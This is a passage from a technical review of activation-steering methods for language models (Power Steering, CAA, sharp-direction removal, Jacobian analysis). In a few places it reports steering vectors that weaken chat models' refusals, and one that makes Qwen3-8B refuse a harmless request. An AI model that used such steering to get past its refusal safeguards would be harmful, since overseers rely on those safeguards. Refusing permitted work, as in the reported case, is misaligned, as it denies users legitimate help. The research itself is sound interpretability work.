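However, the unsteered model could already multiply two numbers with 97.5 per cent accuracy and did well on word problems. Ayyub suggests that the vectors may only help it parse problems written as variable assignments. They didn't make it better at mathematics in general, and accuracy fell on the harder word problems. The scores on those problems are whole percentages, so each may come from 100 answers. If so, the fall to 68 per cent could be partly chance, but the fall to 54 per cent is nearly four standard errors.

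Ayyub attributes the fall to having tuned the push for variable assignments without adjusting it for word problems. This is plausible, since the useful range of strengths varies so much. CAA can also damage mathematical ability. Raj chose CAA settings that preserved accuracy on three other benchmarks, but average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points. Only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear fall individually, because each was tested on 64 questions.

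A steering vector may raise accuracy just by changing how the reply begins. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning and recovered much of the improvement that full training gives a base model. Their last-layer vector acted mainly on the first token, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. In one of Ayyub's examples, the vector from layers 9 and 18 made the reply start with "To solve this". Ayyub does not report starting the unsteered model's reply with the same words, which would show how much of the gain comes from the opening alone.

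He checked whether the successful directions were already present in the model's activations. He projected the last token's unsteered activation onto each direction and compared the projection's size with that for random directions. For the vector from layers 7 and 25, the ratio was 3.68 on arithmetic problems like the original and 0.60 on word problems without mathematics. For the leading vector from the same layers, which did not help, the ratios were 0.34 and 1.33.

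Ayyub takes this as a sign that steering amplifies a computation the model already performs. The vector from layers 9 and 18 fits this interpretation less well, because its ratio was 2.18 on the arithmetic problems and 5.37 on the prompts without mathematics. The test also ignores the sign of the projection, so it cannot distinguish steering that strengthens the existing component from steering that cancels it.

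### The rank of the useful vectors

None of the vectors that succeeded on arithmetic or were chosen in the two-dataset test was the one that J stretches most. Both successful arithmetic vectors are labelled v1, which the post defines in one place as the first singular vector, although v0 is the top vector in its examples. Ayyub contrasts them with unsuccessful vectors labelled v0 from the same pairs of layers, so the successful ones must have ranked second. The Power Steering vectors chosen in the two-dataset test were numbers 9 and 3, which means ninth and third or tenth and fourth, depending on whether the count starts at one or zero. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) argues more generally that the most sensitive directions work against steering.

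The singular values were nearly equal after about the first five, so the order of the later vectors means little. Ayyub's five rounds of power iteration may also not separate these vectors, so a new random start could give a noticeably different ninth vector, even on the same prompt. He acknowledges that the later vectors are noisy and recommends adding spare columns to the block.

Vectors from this part of the spectrum can still steer. In Mack's experiments, too, random mixtures of singular vectors performed about as well as the exponential version of deep causal transcoding. A useful direction may therefore lie in the space of sensitive directions without being a singular vector itself. If so, power iteration narrows the search, but researchers still have to test the candidates.

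If Ayyub computed 12 vectors for each of the 378 layer pairs in the arithmetic case, he had 4,536 candidates to choose from, though many may have been similar. We can tell from the 90 per cent figure that at least one worked very well, but not how many others did or how likely a user would be to find a good vector by trying a single pair of layers. Mack's lack of success with a few derivative-based directions is compatible with this result, since he used an older model and examined far fewer candidates.

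The maps may also have missed useful directions, because Ayyub tested each vector with only one sign, set by the random start. If a behaviour appears for only one sign, this procedure misses it about half the time. The two-dataset test avoided this problem by using both positive and negative strengths.

### Prompts balanced between two behaviours

According to Ayyub, Power Steering works best on "decision forks", prompts that leave the model balanced between two behaviours. A steering vector can then shift the model towards the less likely one. His main example is the corrigibility questions. On other prompts, some vectors weakened a chat model's refusals.

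A simple calculation shows why balance should help. If the model chooses between two answers, the probability of the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the logit difference. Raising m by 2 increases p from 50 to 88 per cent when the answers start level, but only from 1 to 7 per cent when the first answer starts at 1 per cent. A vector with the same effect on the logits therefore changes many more replies when the prompt is balanced.

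This applies to any steering vector, including one from CAA. Balance would favour singular vectors in particular only if it also affected the Jacobian. That could happen if the layers between source and target turn a slight preference into a strong one. Their output would then change fastest near the balance point, and the direction that shifts the preference would have a large singular value there. Ayyub did not measure whether singular values are larger on balanced prompts, so we can't tell from his results whether this explanation is right.

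Independent evidence suggests that models are easier to steer before they settle on an answer. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.2 3B at different points in its reasoning. They built their steering vector from the mean difference in activations between runs that ended with the desired answer and runs that did not. At each token, they generated ten steered continuations and compared how often steered and unsteered continuations reached the desired answer.

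In Zur and colleagues' main example, the model was calculating a percentage profit. Steering it towards the correct answer worked fairly often until it wrote the word "loss", after which the success rate fell almost to zero. Across token positions, the logarithm of steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the desired answer's original probability. They examined only four problems, and their vectors were not singular vectors. Their result supports the general idea of decision forks, but it doesn't show that the Jacobian has any special advantage.

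Ayyub describes a second favourable case, in which the model has an ability that the prompt does not bring out, as in the arithmetic experiment. He suspects that Power Steering can only amplify what a model already tends to do, because J contains only directions to which the model responds. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar limit with other steering vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and prompting scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 88.7.

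Results were weakest on open-ended prompts that asked for stories, role-play or computer code, where most of Ayyub's vectors changed only the style or formatting. The main exception was a low-ranked vector that sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper. The request was harmless, so the model was unlikely to have been balanced between complying and refusing. Ayyub suggests that the Jacobian may expose a wider range of behaviours than the prompt activates, or that refusal may be easy to trigger in this model.

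CAA also has trouble with open-ended writing. Raj tested settings that had passed the multiple-choice selection by having a language model score the written replies from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. For sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), steering worked in both directions. The mean score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 after a negative push and 2.77 after a positive push. For hallucination (made-up information), a push in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

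## When the most sensitive directions spoil steering

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues trace many of CAA's failures to the directions the model is most sensitive to, and report that CAA works better without those directions. Power Steering uses such directions as steering vectors, so the two results seem to conflict.

### How often CAA pushes the wrong way

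In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they built a vector from 250 questions, then measured the logit difference m on 500 others with and without steering. Steering lowered m on about a third of the questions, shifting the model towards the wrong answer. This share, the anti-steer rate, ranged from 3 per cent on the best dataset to 50 per cent on the worst.

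Datasets were easier to steer when their individual differences agreed in direction and when the positive and negative activations overlapped little along the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of the average m against the strength α. Its best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. In artificial activations generated with a known behaviour direction, this ratio closely tracked the cosine between the CAA vector and the true direction, which suggests that CAA often fails because noisy examples give it a poor vector.

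Changing the examples did not solve the problem. In his thesis, Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Cosines between the resulting vectors were as low as 0.07, yet each vector moved between 29 and 43 per cent of test questions the wrong way. Braun concludes that no single direction represents some behaviours well. His finding that a linear classifier fully separated the two groups of activations, even in a dataset that was hard to steer, does not contradict this. He trained and tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points.

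We can use the Jacobian to explain these reversals. Let g(x) be the gradient of m with respect to the activation at the steered layer. For small positive α, adding αv changes m by about α g(x)·v, so a push meant to raise m lowers it on inputs where g(x)·v is negative. Reversing v would raise m on those inputs but lower it on the others. The choice of layer can also cause reversals. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs an example with four inputs, two of which need steering at one layer and two at another. Steering any of them at the wrong layer moves its behaviour away from the target.

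### The steering Hessian

Azizi and colleagues study which parts of v make the model's behaviour unstable. They choose a token y that would begin a reply with the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Their loss L(v) is the average over inputs of −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the steered model starts its reply with y. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. They call its eigenvectors sharp if their eigenvalues are large in absolute value, and flat if the eigenvalues are close to zero.

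The chain rule splits H into two terms. Let z be the logits, J the Jacobian from the steered activation h + αv to z, and p the vector of token probabilities. The derivative of −log p(y) with respect to z is p − e, where e has a 1 in the place of y and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of L is therefore the average of αJᵀ(p − e). Moving v changes both p and J, so differentiating again gives

H = α² × average of [Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (pⱼ − eⱼ)Kⱼ],

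where Kⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of logit j with respect to the activation. The first part, known as the Gauss–Newton term, is the sensitivity matrix for the Fisher metric, averaged over inputs. As Wang and colleagues point out, it is the same whichever token is y. It measures how far a push would move the predictions, but contains no information about whether the push would favour the intended behaviour. Only the second part depends on y.

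Azizi and colleagues state that the Gauss–Newton term usually dominates but do not report how large each part is. Suppose only two tokens have appreciable probability, and let K be the second derivative of m. Then each input contributes p(1 − p)ggᵀ − (1 − p)K to H, up to the factor α², where p is now the probability of y. When p is 0.01, the weight on ggᵀ, the Gauss–Newton part, is 0.0099 and the weight on K is 0.99. The K term can therefore matter most when the model is unlikely to show the behaviour, which is when people want to steer it. With a full vocabulary, uncertainty among the other tokens also adds to the Gauss–Newton term, so the imbalance may be smaller.

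If the Gauss–Newton term dominates, the sharp directions are closely related to the Jacobian's top singular directions, but they differ because the Fisher metric replaces Euclidean length, J is computed at the steered activation, and the matrix is an average over several prompts. As in the hidden-layer attack on image classifiers, opposite responses on different prompts do not cancel. A direction that raises m by 3 on every prompt can be exactly as sharp as one that raises it by 3 on half of them and lowers it by 3 on the rest.

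### Sharp removal

To clean a CAA vector, Azizi and colleagues remove its component along the sharp directions:

1. Compute the CAA vector v from 20 pairs of contrasting examples.
2. Run 40 rounds of the Lanczos algorithm on 12 other prompts to estimate the eigenvectors of H. For each direction u, the program gets Hu from the difference between the gradients of L at v + 0.01u and v − 0.01u.
3. Keep the 15 eigenvectors e₁ to e₁₅ with the largest absolute eigenvalues.
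4. Replace v with v − Σᵢ (eᵢ·v)eᵢ.

This takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card. The sharp part, which step 4 removes, contains 1 to 5 per cent of v's squared length. Fifteen random directions would contain about 0.4 per cent, so CAA vectors align with the sharp directions more than random vectors would. The cleaned vector still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.974 with the original.

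They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four behaviours at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. The ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues they found ranged from 50 to 3,727. This ratio depends partly on how many rounds the algorithm runs, because more rounds find smaller eigenvalues. In one condition, it rose from 766 with 20 rounds to 1,488 with 80.

They then scaled the sharp part back up and steered 100 new prompts with it alone, at ten strengths. The table gives the range of anti-steer rates over the three layers:

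| Intended behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 69–77% | 76–88% | 60–75% |
| Correcting misconceptions | 53–96% | 99–100% | 76–88% |
| Respectful replies to provocation | 69–100% | 90–97% | 80–89% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 97–99% | 100% | 61–72% |

Removing the sharp part improved the models' written replies. Azizi and colleagues found that the cleaned vector scored higher than ordinary CAA in all 25 conditions they compared, which covered three of the behaviours. In one condition on Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. On misconceptions, CAA had made the models less honest, and removal mainly reduced this effect. It raised scores there by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 200 prompts per condition. On refusal, CAA had the opposite of its intended effect on two of the models, and removal corrected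 this.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower curvature. They say that removing the part of v in the sharp directions reduces the curvature along v by a factor of λ₁/λ₁₆, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the sixteenth, which had a median of 4. But this assumes that v originally lay along the top eigenvector. At most 5 per cent of v's squared length was in the sharp directions, so that part contributed at most 0.05λ₁ to the curvature. Since λ₁₆ was never below about 0.08λ₁, the rest of v could contribute more than the part that was removed.

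The effect on the predictions is clearer. On Llama at a strength of 3, CAA and its sharp part each moved the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of about 19, and removing the sharp part from CAA cut the divergence by a factor of three to four. A divergence of 19 is very large, which suggests that the CAA push was far too strong. A weaker push would also have disturbed the predictions less, since for small pushes halving the strength divides the divergence by four. Azizi and colleagues used fixed strengths of 3 or 5 for both vectors in the 25 comparisons. The results therefore show that removal helps when the push is strong, but not that it beats CAA at CAA's best strength.

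Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using a related method. It looks for the push that changes a concept by a given amount while changing the predictions as little as possible. The best push's component along the i-th eigenvector of the sensitivity matrix is proportional to qᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue and qᵢ is the component of the concept score's gradient along that eigenvector. They compared methods at equal effect on three verb-form changes, such as "run" to "runs". CAA disturbed unrelated predictions by a median of 1.4 times as much as their method on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times on Qwen3-8B.

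The formula gives sharp directions less weight but does not discard them. Suppose the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and q is (10, 1). The push that raises the concept score by 2 while changing the predictions least is (0.1, 1), with a KL divergence of about 1. Using only the flat direction would require (0, 2), with a divergence of about 2. Removing too many directions can also do harm in practice. On misconceptions with Llama, removing 5 directions brought honesty back to the unsteered level, but removing 25 left it lower than with ordinary CAA.

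### What a sign flip would do

Azizi and colleagues say the reversals occur because J varies erratically between inputs, which makes the effects of a push along a sharp direction unpredictable, but they do not measure this variation. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) sampled layer Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B on different inputs and found similar singular values and well-aligned leading output directions.

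Erratic effects should also help about as many inputs as they harm. A vector that moves m the wrong way on every input has a consistent effect, and a small push in the opposite direction would move m the right way on all of them. If the 100 per cent rates on Llama reflect such an effect, the sharp part contains a good steering direction with the wrong sign.

However, these rates may partly reflect how anti-steering is measured. Braun and colleagues count an input as anti-steered if steering lowers m, but Azizi and colleagues count it if the target token is less likely than its opposite after steering, even if it was already less likely before. A vector with no effect would therefore get the unsteered model's rate, which they do not report. Random vectors scored 60 to 86 per cent in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for the sharp part are no higher than 86 per cent. The clearest evidence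 of a real reversal comes from the other 17 rates, ten of which are from Llama.

The same problem affects the flat directions. Azizi and colleagues steered with the projection of v onto the 15 flattest directions they found. At the best layer for each model and behaviour, the projection's anti-steer rate ranged from 0 to 71 per cent and was below that of random vectors in 11 of 12 cases. They take this as evidence that flat directions steer consistently. But if flat directions barely affect the logits, as they also argue, a low rate may only mean that the target was already the more likely output without steering.

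They reversed the sign of the sharp part only for refusal and only in written replies. If the sharp part consistently weakens refusal, its negative should strengthen it. This happened on Llama, which refused all 100 requests, up from 92 without steering, though the published examples repeat a single phrase over and over. On Qwen, the negative lowered the refusal rate from 94 to 58 per cent, and almost all the other replies were incoherent. With its original sign, the sharp part made both models refuse at least 95 per cent of harmless requests, even though it had made the target token for refusal less likely than its opposite on nearly every input.

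Azizi and colleagues conclude that sharp directions are noise. That fits the written replies better than the first-token results, but the two sets of results are compatible. The anti-steer rate compares only the target token with its opposite, while a reply depends on the whole vocabulary. A strong push along a sharp direction moves many logits, and with either sign, a third token's logit may rise fastest. The text can then break down with both signs even if the logit difference between the target and its opposite responds consistently.

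Reversing the whole CAA vector does not fully repair it either. On misconceptions, the reversed vector did worse than the original in 6 of 10 conditions. On refusal, where CAA had the opposite of the intended effect, reversing the vector recovered part of the loss, but the cleaned vector still did 23 to 38 percentage points better than the reversed one.

Subtracting the sharp part twice, as GeoSteer does with the component along v₁, reverses its sign and would help separate the two explanations. If the sharp part consistently pushes the wrong way, reversing it should help more than removing it. If it disrupts the text with either sign, reversing it should bring the damage back.

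### Reconciling the result with Power Steering

*Power Steering* and sharp removal differ in almost every step between computing a matrix and judging a vector:

| | Power Steering | Sharp part of CAA |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a large effect | Change in a later layer's activations | Curvature of the loss on a target token |
| Prompts used for the derivatives | Usually one, unsteered | 12, steered with CAA |
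| Vector tested | A single singular vector | CAA's projection onto 15 directions |
| Sign | Both signs, in the comparison with CAA | The sign it has in the CAA vector |
| Choice of vector | Best of 12, after seeing the effects | Fixed beforehand |
| Measure of success | Change in m, and answers chosen | Whether the target token beats its opposite |

Differences in how the two experiments choose a direction and its sign could account for much of the conflict. Suppose a sensitive direction changes m in the same way on most inputs. Ayyub's procedure can find it among 12 candidates and then use whichever sign produces the wanted behaviour. In Azizi and colleagues' test, the examples used to compute the CAA vector determine the sign. If they set it wrongly, the same direction will look useful in one experiment and harmful in the other.

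The sharp part has the wrong sign too often for chance alone to explain. Azizi and colleagues used only 20 pairs, and Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples can vary widely, but random errors would still give the sharp part the right sign about half the time. Azizi and colleagues suggest, but do not directly test, that sharp directions respond to surface features, such as word choice and reply format, which may go with the opposite of the intended behaviour in the examples.

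The sharp part is one particular mixture of 15 eigenvectors, determined by the projection. Azizi and colleagues do not report steering along any of these eigenvectors separately, so other directions in the same space could steer well. The singular vectors that worked best for Ayyub were also not the top ones.

The measure exaggerates the difference between the two results. Azizi and colleagues would count a prompt as anti-steered whenever Ayyub's vector left m on the wrong side of zero, even if the vector had moved m in the right direction.

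The findings on refusal partly agree. Ayyub reports that in Qwen3-8B the top singular vector at six source layers weakened refusals on the prompt he used to compute it, and Ayyub and Strand found that some vectors from that prompt also worked on other kinds of request. In Azizi and colleagues' first-token test, the sharp part also worked against refusal. Ayyub counted this effect as a success because he was looking for a change in behaviour, while Azizi and colleagues counted it as a failure because they wanted more refusals. In both experiments, strong pushes along sensitive directions could also garble the model's answers.

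The choice of metric might still matter, since the Euclidean and Fisher metrics can favour different directions. Neither group measured how much singular vectors and sharp directions overlap in the same model. To test whether the two methods have found the same directions, one could compute both sets at one layer, push along each direction with both signs, and compare m with its unsteered value.

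## How far the directions agree between prompts, tokens and layers

A singular direction is computed for one input and one pair of layers. Whether it can be reused on another prompt, at another token or in another layer depends on how far it turns when the Jacobian changes. That angle depends on the size of the change and on the spectral gap, the difference between neighbouring singular values.

### How far a direction can turn

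Suppose J is the Jacobian on one prompt and J + E is the Jacobian on another. The largest singular value of E, written ‖E‖, measures the size of the change. Wedin's theorem, from 1972, limits how far the space that v₁ to vₖ span can turn. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, use it in the form

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖),

where the σ are the singular values of J and θ is the largest angle between the old space and the new one. In words, the space can turn only a little if the change in the matrix is small compared with the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. With k = 1, the space is just the line along the top singular direction. The bound is useful only when ‖E‖ is less than half the gap, because beyond that it permits any angle.

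For example, the matrix diag(1.01, 1), with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has top singular direction (1, 0), while diag(1, 1.01) has (0, 1). No entry differs by more than 0.01, but the top directions are 90 degrees apart. The gap between the singular values is also 0.01, so Wedin's theorem doesn't limit how far the top direction can turn.

The two directions still span the same plane. This must be true in two dimensions, but it also holds if both matrices have a third diagonal entry of 0.1. The relevant gap is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the bound limits the plane's rotation to at most 0.65 degrees. A space of sensitive directions can therefore be stable even when the individual singular vectors in it are not.

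The top two singular values that Islam and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, 615.3 and 386.9, are much further apart, but the bound guarantees that the top direction stays within 30 degrees only if the Jacobian changes by less than about 76, or 12 per cent of σ₁. The bound is usually weaker for lower-ranked directions because the gaps between their singular values are smaller. Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the singular values of four language models. If σₖ were σ₁/k, for instance, the gap after the first singular value would be half of σ₁, and the gap after the tenth would be less than 1 per cent of it. A spectrum this smooth also has no natural cutoff for choosing a stable subspace.

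The bound describes the worst case, so how much the directions turn in practice has to be measured. For example, doubling every entry of J makes E as large as J but leaves the singular vectors unchanged.

### Coupling between transformer blocks

Each transformer layer, or block, adds its output to the residual stream, so the Jacobian from a token's vector before the block to its vector after the block is I + R. The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, which passes the old vector on unchanged, and R comes from the block's own computation. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares the matrices R of different blocks and tokens in more than 30 open language models.

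To compare R with another such matrix R′, they take the top K left and right singular vectors of R′, as the columns of U′ and V′, and compute

A = U′ᵀ R V′.

If R has the same leading singular vectors, A is a diagonal matrix S containing the top K singular values of R. The coupling score is 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (the sum of those singular values), where ‖A − S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A − S. The arbitrary signs of the singular vectors do not affect the score, because each left vector changes sign together with its right vector.

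In trained models, the plots of A show a clear diagonal with small entries elsewhere, both between layers and between tokens. With random weights, the pattern appears only when R and R′ are the same matrix. The example for layers uses blocks 9 to 16 and the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is". Between tokens, agreement was strong for the matrices that describe how a token's vector affects itself. For the effect of one token on another, it was clear for some pairs and weak for others. Across the published training checkpoints of two Pythia models, coupling grew and became strongest between nearby layers.

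A is high only if both the input and output directions match. If two blocks respond to the same input direction but their responses are perpendicular, A is zero. The score can therefore miss a shared input direction, which is what matters when reusing a steering vector.

The score can also be high without any alignment. For unrelated matrices, A is close to zero, and if the top K singular values are equal, the score is 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 410. The plots of A are therefore better evidence of alignment than the score.

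In the paper's best-known result, average coupling between layers accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores across models (R² = 0.8), more than parameter count, depth or width did. K was a tenth of the model's width in this comparison, so the coupling score depends heavily on how evenly the singular values are spread. Better models also tend to have had more training, which increases coupling. Aubry and colleagues found a closer relationship (R² = 0.93) in three small image classifiers, but their data points were successive checkpoints, and both coupling and accuracy rise during training.

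The scores are averages over prompts from six benchmarks, but each comparison was between two Jacobians from the same prompt, so the scores don't measure agreement between prompts. Two prompts can have equally well-coupled layers and still have completely different leading directions.

### What the skip connection changes

Leaving out the identity matrix that the skip connection adds to the Jacobian can change the singular vectors a great deal. For example, if R has rows (0, 0.1) and (0, 0), its top input direction is (0, 1) and its top output direction is (1, 0). With the skip connection, the Jacobian has rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1). Its top input direction is about (0.69, 0.72), which is 44 degrees from that of R, and its top output direction is about (0.72, 0.69). The input and output directions are therefore 3 degrees apart with the identity included, whereas those of R are perpendicular.

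A push on the residual stream passes through the skip connection as well as the block, so I + R is the matrix that matters for steering. Fernando and Guitchounts studied both versions. For the full Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B, they report these values, where the condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and the last column is the input–output overlap from the first section:

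| Layers | Condition number | Mean input–output overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | about 10⁶ | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 0.56 |

Without the skip connection, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The similarity between input and output directions in late layers therefore comes mainly from the identity matrix, as in the 2-by-2 example. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so it does not give the gaps between singular values used in Wedin's bound.

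Fernando and Guitchounts also compared each layer's leading output directions with the next layer's leading input directions. In Llama the average overlap was 0.016, exactly what chance would give, and removing the skip connection raised it only to 0.019. A layer's strongest responses therefore do not usually lie along the directions the next layer is most sensitive to. This result is compatible with block coupling, which compares inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs. It fits less well with Aubry and colleagues' simplified model of why activations grow with depth, in which each block's input and output directions are the same.

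However, the layers are related. In a control experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts applied a different random rotation to each layer's average Jacobian. This preserves the layer's singular values and the angles between its own input and output directions, but destroys any relationship between layers. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of all the layers combined rose from 55.5 to 305, close to the value of 326 before training. In Llama, it rose only from 7.1 to 16.5. So at least in OLMo, training coordinates the layers in a way that barely shows in the overlap between neighbours.

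These experiments give little evidence about how the directions differ between prompts. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and showed how the condition number varied, but they took the singular vectors from each layer's average Jacobian. They also ran each block on the last token alone, so attention could not bring in information from earlier tokens at that layer. This probably makes the Jacobians more alike than they would be in normal use.

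### One source layer and several target layers

Power Steering uses Jacobians that span many layers and include the skip connections. In his map of Qwen3-8B, Ayyub found that the top singular vector at a given source layer hardly depended on the target layer. For example, the vector computed from layer 14 to layer 19 had a cosine of 0.96 with the one from layer 14 to layer 27. Two random vectors in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

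The chain rule suggests why a direction that dominates at layer 19 would often still dominate at layer 27. The Jacobian from layer 14 to layer 27 is BA, where A is the Jacobian from layer 14 to 19 and B is the Jacobian from 19 to 27. If A is diag(10, 1), its top direction is (1, 0). If B is diag(1, 5), the product is diag(10, 5), which has the same top direction. To change that direction, B would have to amplify the second coordinate more than ten times as much as the first.

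The vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions and did not lie in a common subspace, even though the top vectors from six source layers all weakened the model's refusal of the same request. The chain rule can explain this too. Suppose the layers after layer 14 respond only to (1, 0), and the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 14 is the non-normal matrix from the first section, with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The most effective push at layer 14 is then (1, 0). The most effective push at layer 7 has a cosine of only 0.10 with (1, 0), but by layer 14 it lies almost along (1, 0), so pushes at the two layers can have nearly the same effect even though their directions look unrelated.

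Ayyub did not test this explanation. One could test it by following the layer-7 vector forward to layer 14 and comparing the result with the vector found there. Either way, a vector from one source layer can't simply be added at another. Several perpendicular vectors from the same pair of layers also weakened refusal, so more than one direction has this effect even within one layer.

### A linear map that is exact for one prompt

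Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, studies a different matrix, the detached Jacobian. He runs a language model on a prompt and freezes some quantities at the values they take there: the divisors in the normalisation layers, the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, and the weights that attention gives to each token. What remains is linear in the token embeddings, so the final hidden state y is exactly

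y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian. In single precision the relative error is about one part in a million. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way.

The detached Jacobian does not measure sensitivity, however, because changing the input also changes the frozen quantities. For example, the activation function Swish is x·s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = −2, s is about 0.119. Freezing it gives the map 0.119x, which correctly returns −0.238. But the true slope at that point is about −0.091, so a small increase in x lowers the output of Swish, while it raises the output of the frozen map.

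Golden interpreted the singular vectors by finding the tokens with the closest embeddings. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "one", while the input directions decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some unrelated words. In other models, leading vectors decoded to words about bridges and the San Francisco area.

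Some of the output directions should decode to words related to the prediction, because the detached Jacobians add up to the final hidden state, which the model decodes into the prediction, and a few singular vectors account for most of each matrix. The decoded words therefore describe what makes up the model's output, but they do not show which perturbation would change it.

Golden computed the map from the embeddings to each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and compared its top two singular vectors with those of the map to the final layer. The vectors had almost no overlap for the first ten layers and began to approach their final directions from layer 11. Ayyub's result on Qwen3-8B was different, but the two studies used different matrices, and Golden's maps start from the input rather than a middle layer.

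He also used a detached Jacobian from one prompt to steer another. He computed it at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by it, and mixed the result into the new prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about visiting Arizona with a made-up trail in the Grand Canyon called "Bright Golden Gate Bridge".

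Golden calls these results a pilot and shows three examples. He does not compare the method with mixing in the activations from "The Golden Gate", which might work just as well. Successful steering also does not imply that the prompts have similar Jacobians. Golden expects the detached Jacobian to be very different even at inputs close to the one where he computed it, though he does not measure how quickly it changes.

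### Comparisons across prompts

Ostrow and colleagues made the widest comparison, computing 768 Jacobians in each of four models. They used eight token positions in each of 96 texts, which included news, poems, contracts, recipes, code and Wikipedia articles in six languages. Each Jacobian describes how a small change to a token's vector in the middle layer affects the next token's vector in the last layer. Because these vectors belong to different tokens, the skip connection adds no identity matrix that would make the Jacobians look alike.

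For every pair of Jacobians, they measured the distance between the spaces spanned by the top 100 singular vectors, which is zero for identical spaces and about 14.1 for perpendicular ones. They show these distances only as a two-dimensional map of points, so readers can't tell how much the spaces for two prompts typically overlap. They did not compare the top singular vectors individually. They also tested whether a fixed push has a consistent effect across prompts, but they took the directions for that test from an averaged Jacobian.

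*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) gives figures for one narrow task, subject-verb agreement. The output for each prompt is a single number, so each Jacobian has one row and only one sensitive direction. The paper stacked the rows from many prompts and found that the stack's second singular direction had between 1/531 and 1/40 of the energy of the first. Even at 1/40, a typical row lies within about 9 degrees of a shared line if the remaining directions contribute little.

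Part of this strong agreement comes from where the paper measured. In GPT-2 Large it used the final normalised state, where the map to the logits is linear and therefore the same for every prompt. One layer earlier, the ratio was still about 1/2,500, but little nonlinear computation remains after that point to make the directions differ. Like the Gauss–Newton term in the previous section, the energy ratio does not show whether a push helps or hurts on a given prompt.

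In the Gemma-2-2B experiment from the previous section, the Jacobians' leading output directions aligned well across inputs, but a steering vector has to match an input direction. A single universal perturbation can disturb many images without being close to the top singular direction of any of them.

None of these studies reports how similar the top input direction v₁ between two layers is across ordinary prompts. One could measure this by computing v₁ for the same pair of layers on a few hundred prompts and recording the absolute cosine between each pair of vectors, along with the spectral gap. Repeating this for the top 5 or 10 directions would show whether the subspace they span is more stable than the individual vectors. The cosine doesn't measure the effect on behaviour, so the test should also add one prompt's vector to the activations on all the other prompts and count how often the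 logit difference moves the same way.

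## What averaging Jacobians over many prompts keeps

When sensitive directions differ between prompts, researchers can average over many prompts to look for what those prompts share. The result depends on whether they average the Jacobians J or the sensitivity matrices JᵀJ.

Suppose the Jacobian J is uvᵀ on one prompt and −uvᵀ on another, where u and v are unit vectors. A unit push along v moves the output by 1 on both prompts, but in opposite directions. The mean of the two Jacobians is zero, so it retains no information about v. The sensitivity matrix JᵀJ is vvᵀ on both prompts because the minus signs cancel. The mean of the sensitivity matrices is therefore also vvᵀ, and its top eigenvector is v.

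More generally, if J̄ is the mean Jacobian over a set of prompts, every unit direction v satisfies

mean of ‖Jv‖² = ‖J̄v‖² + mean of ‖(J − J̄)v‖².

The left side is the average squared response, which the mean sensitivity matrix measures. The first term on the right comes from the average response, which J̄ measures, and the second comes from the variation between prompts.

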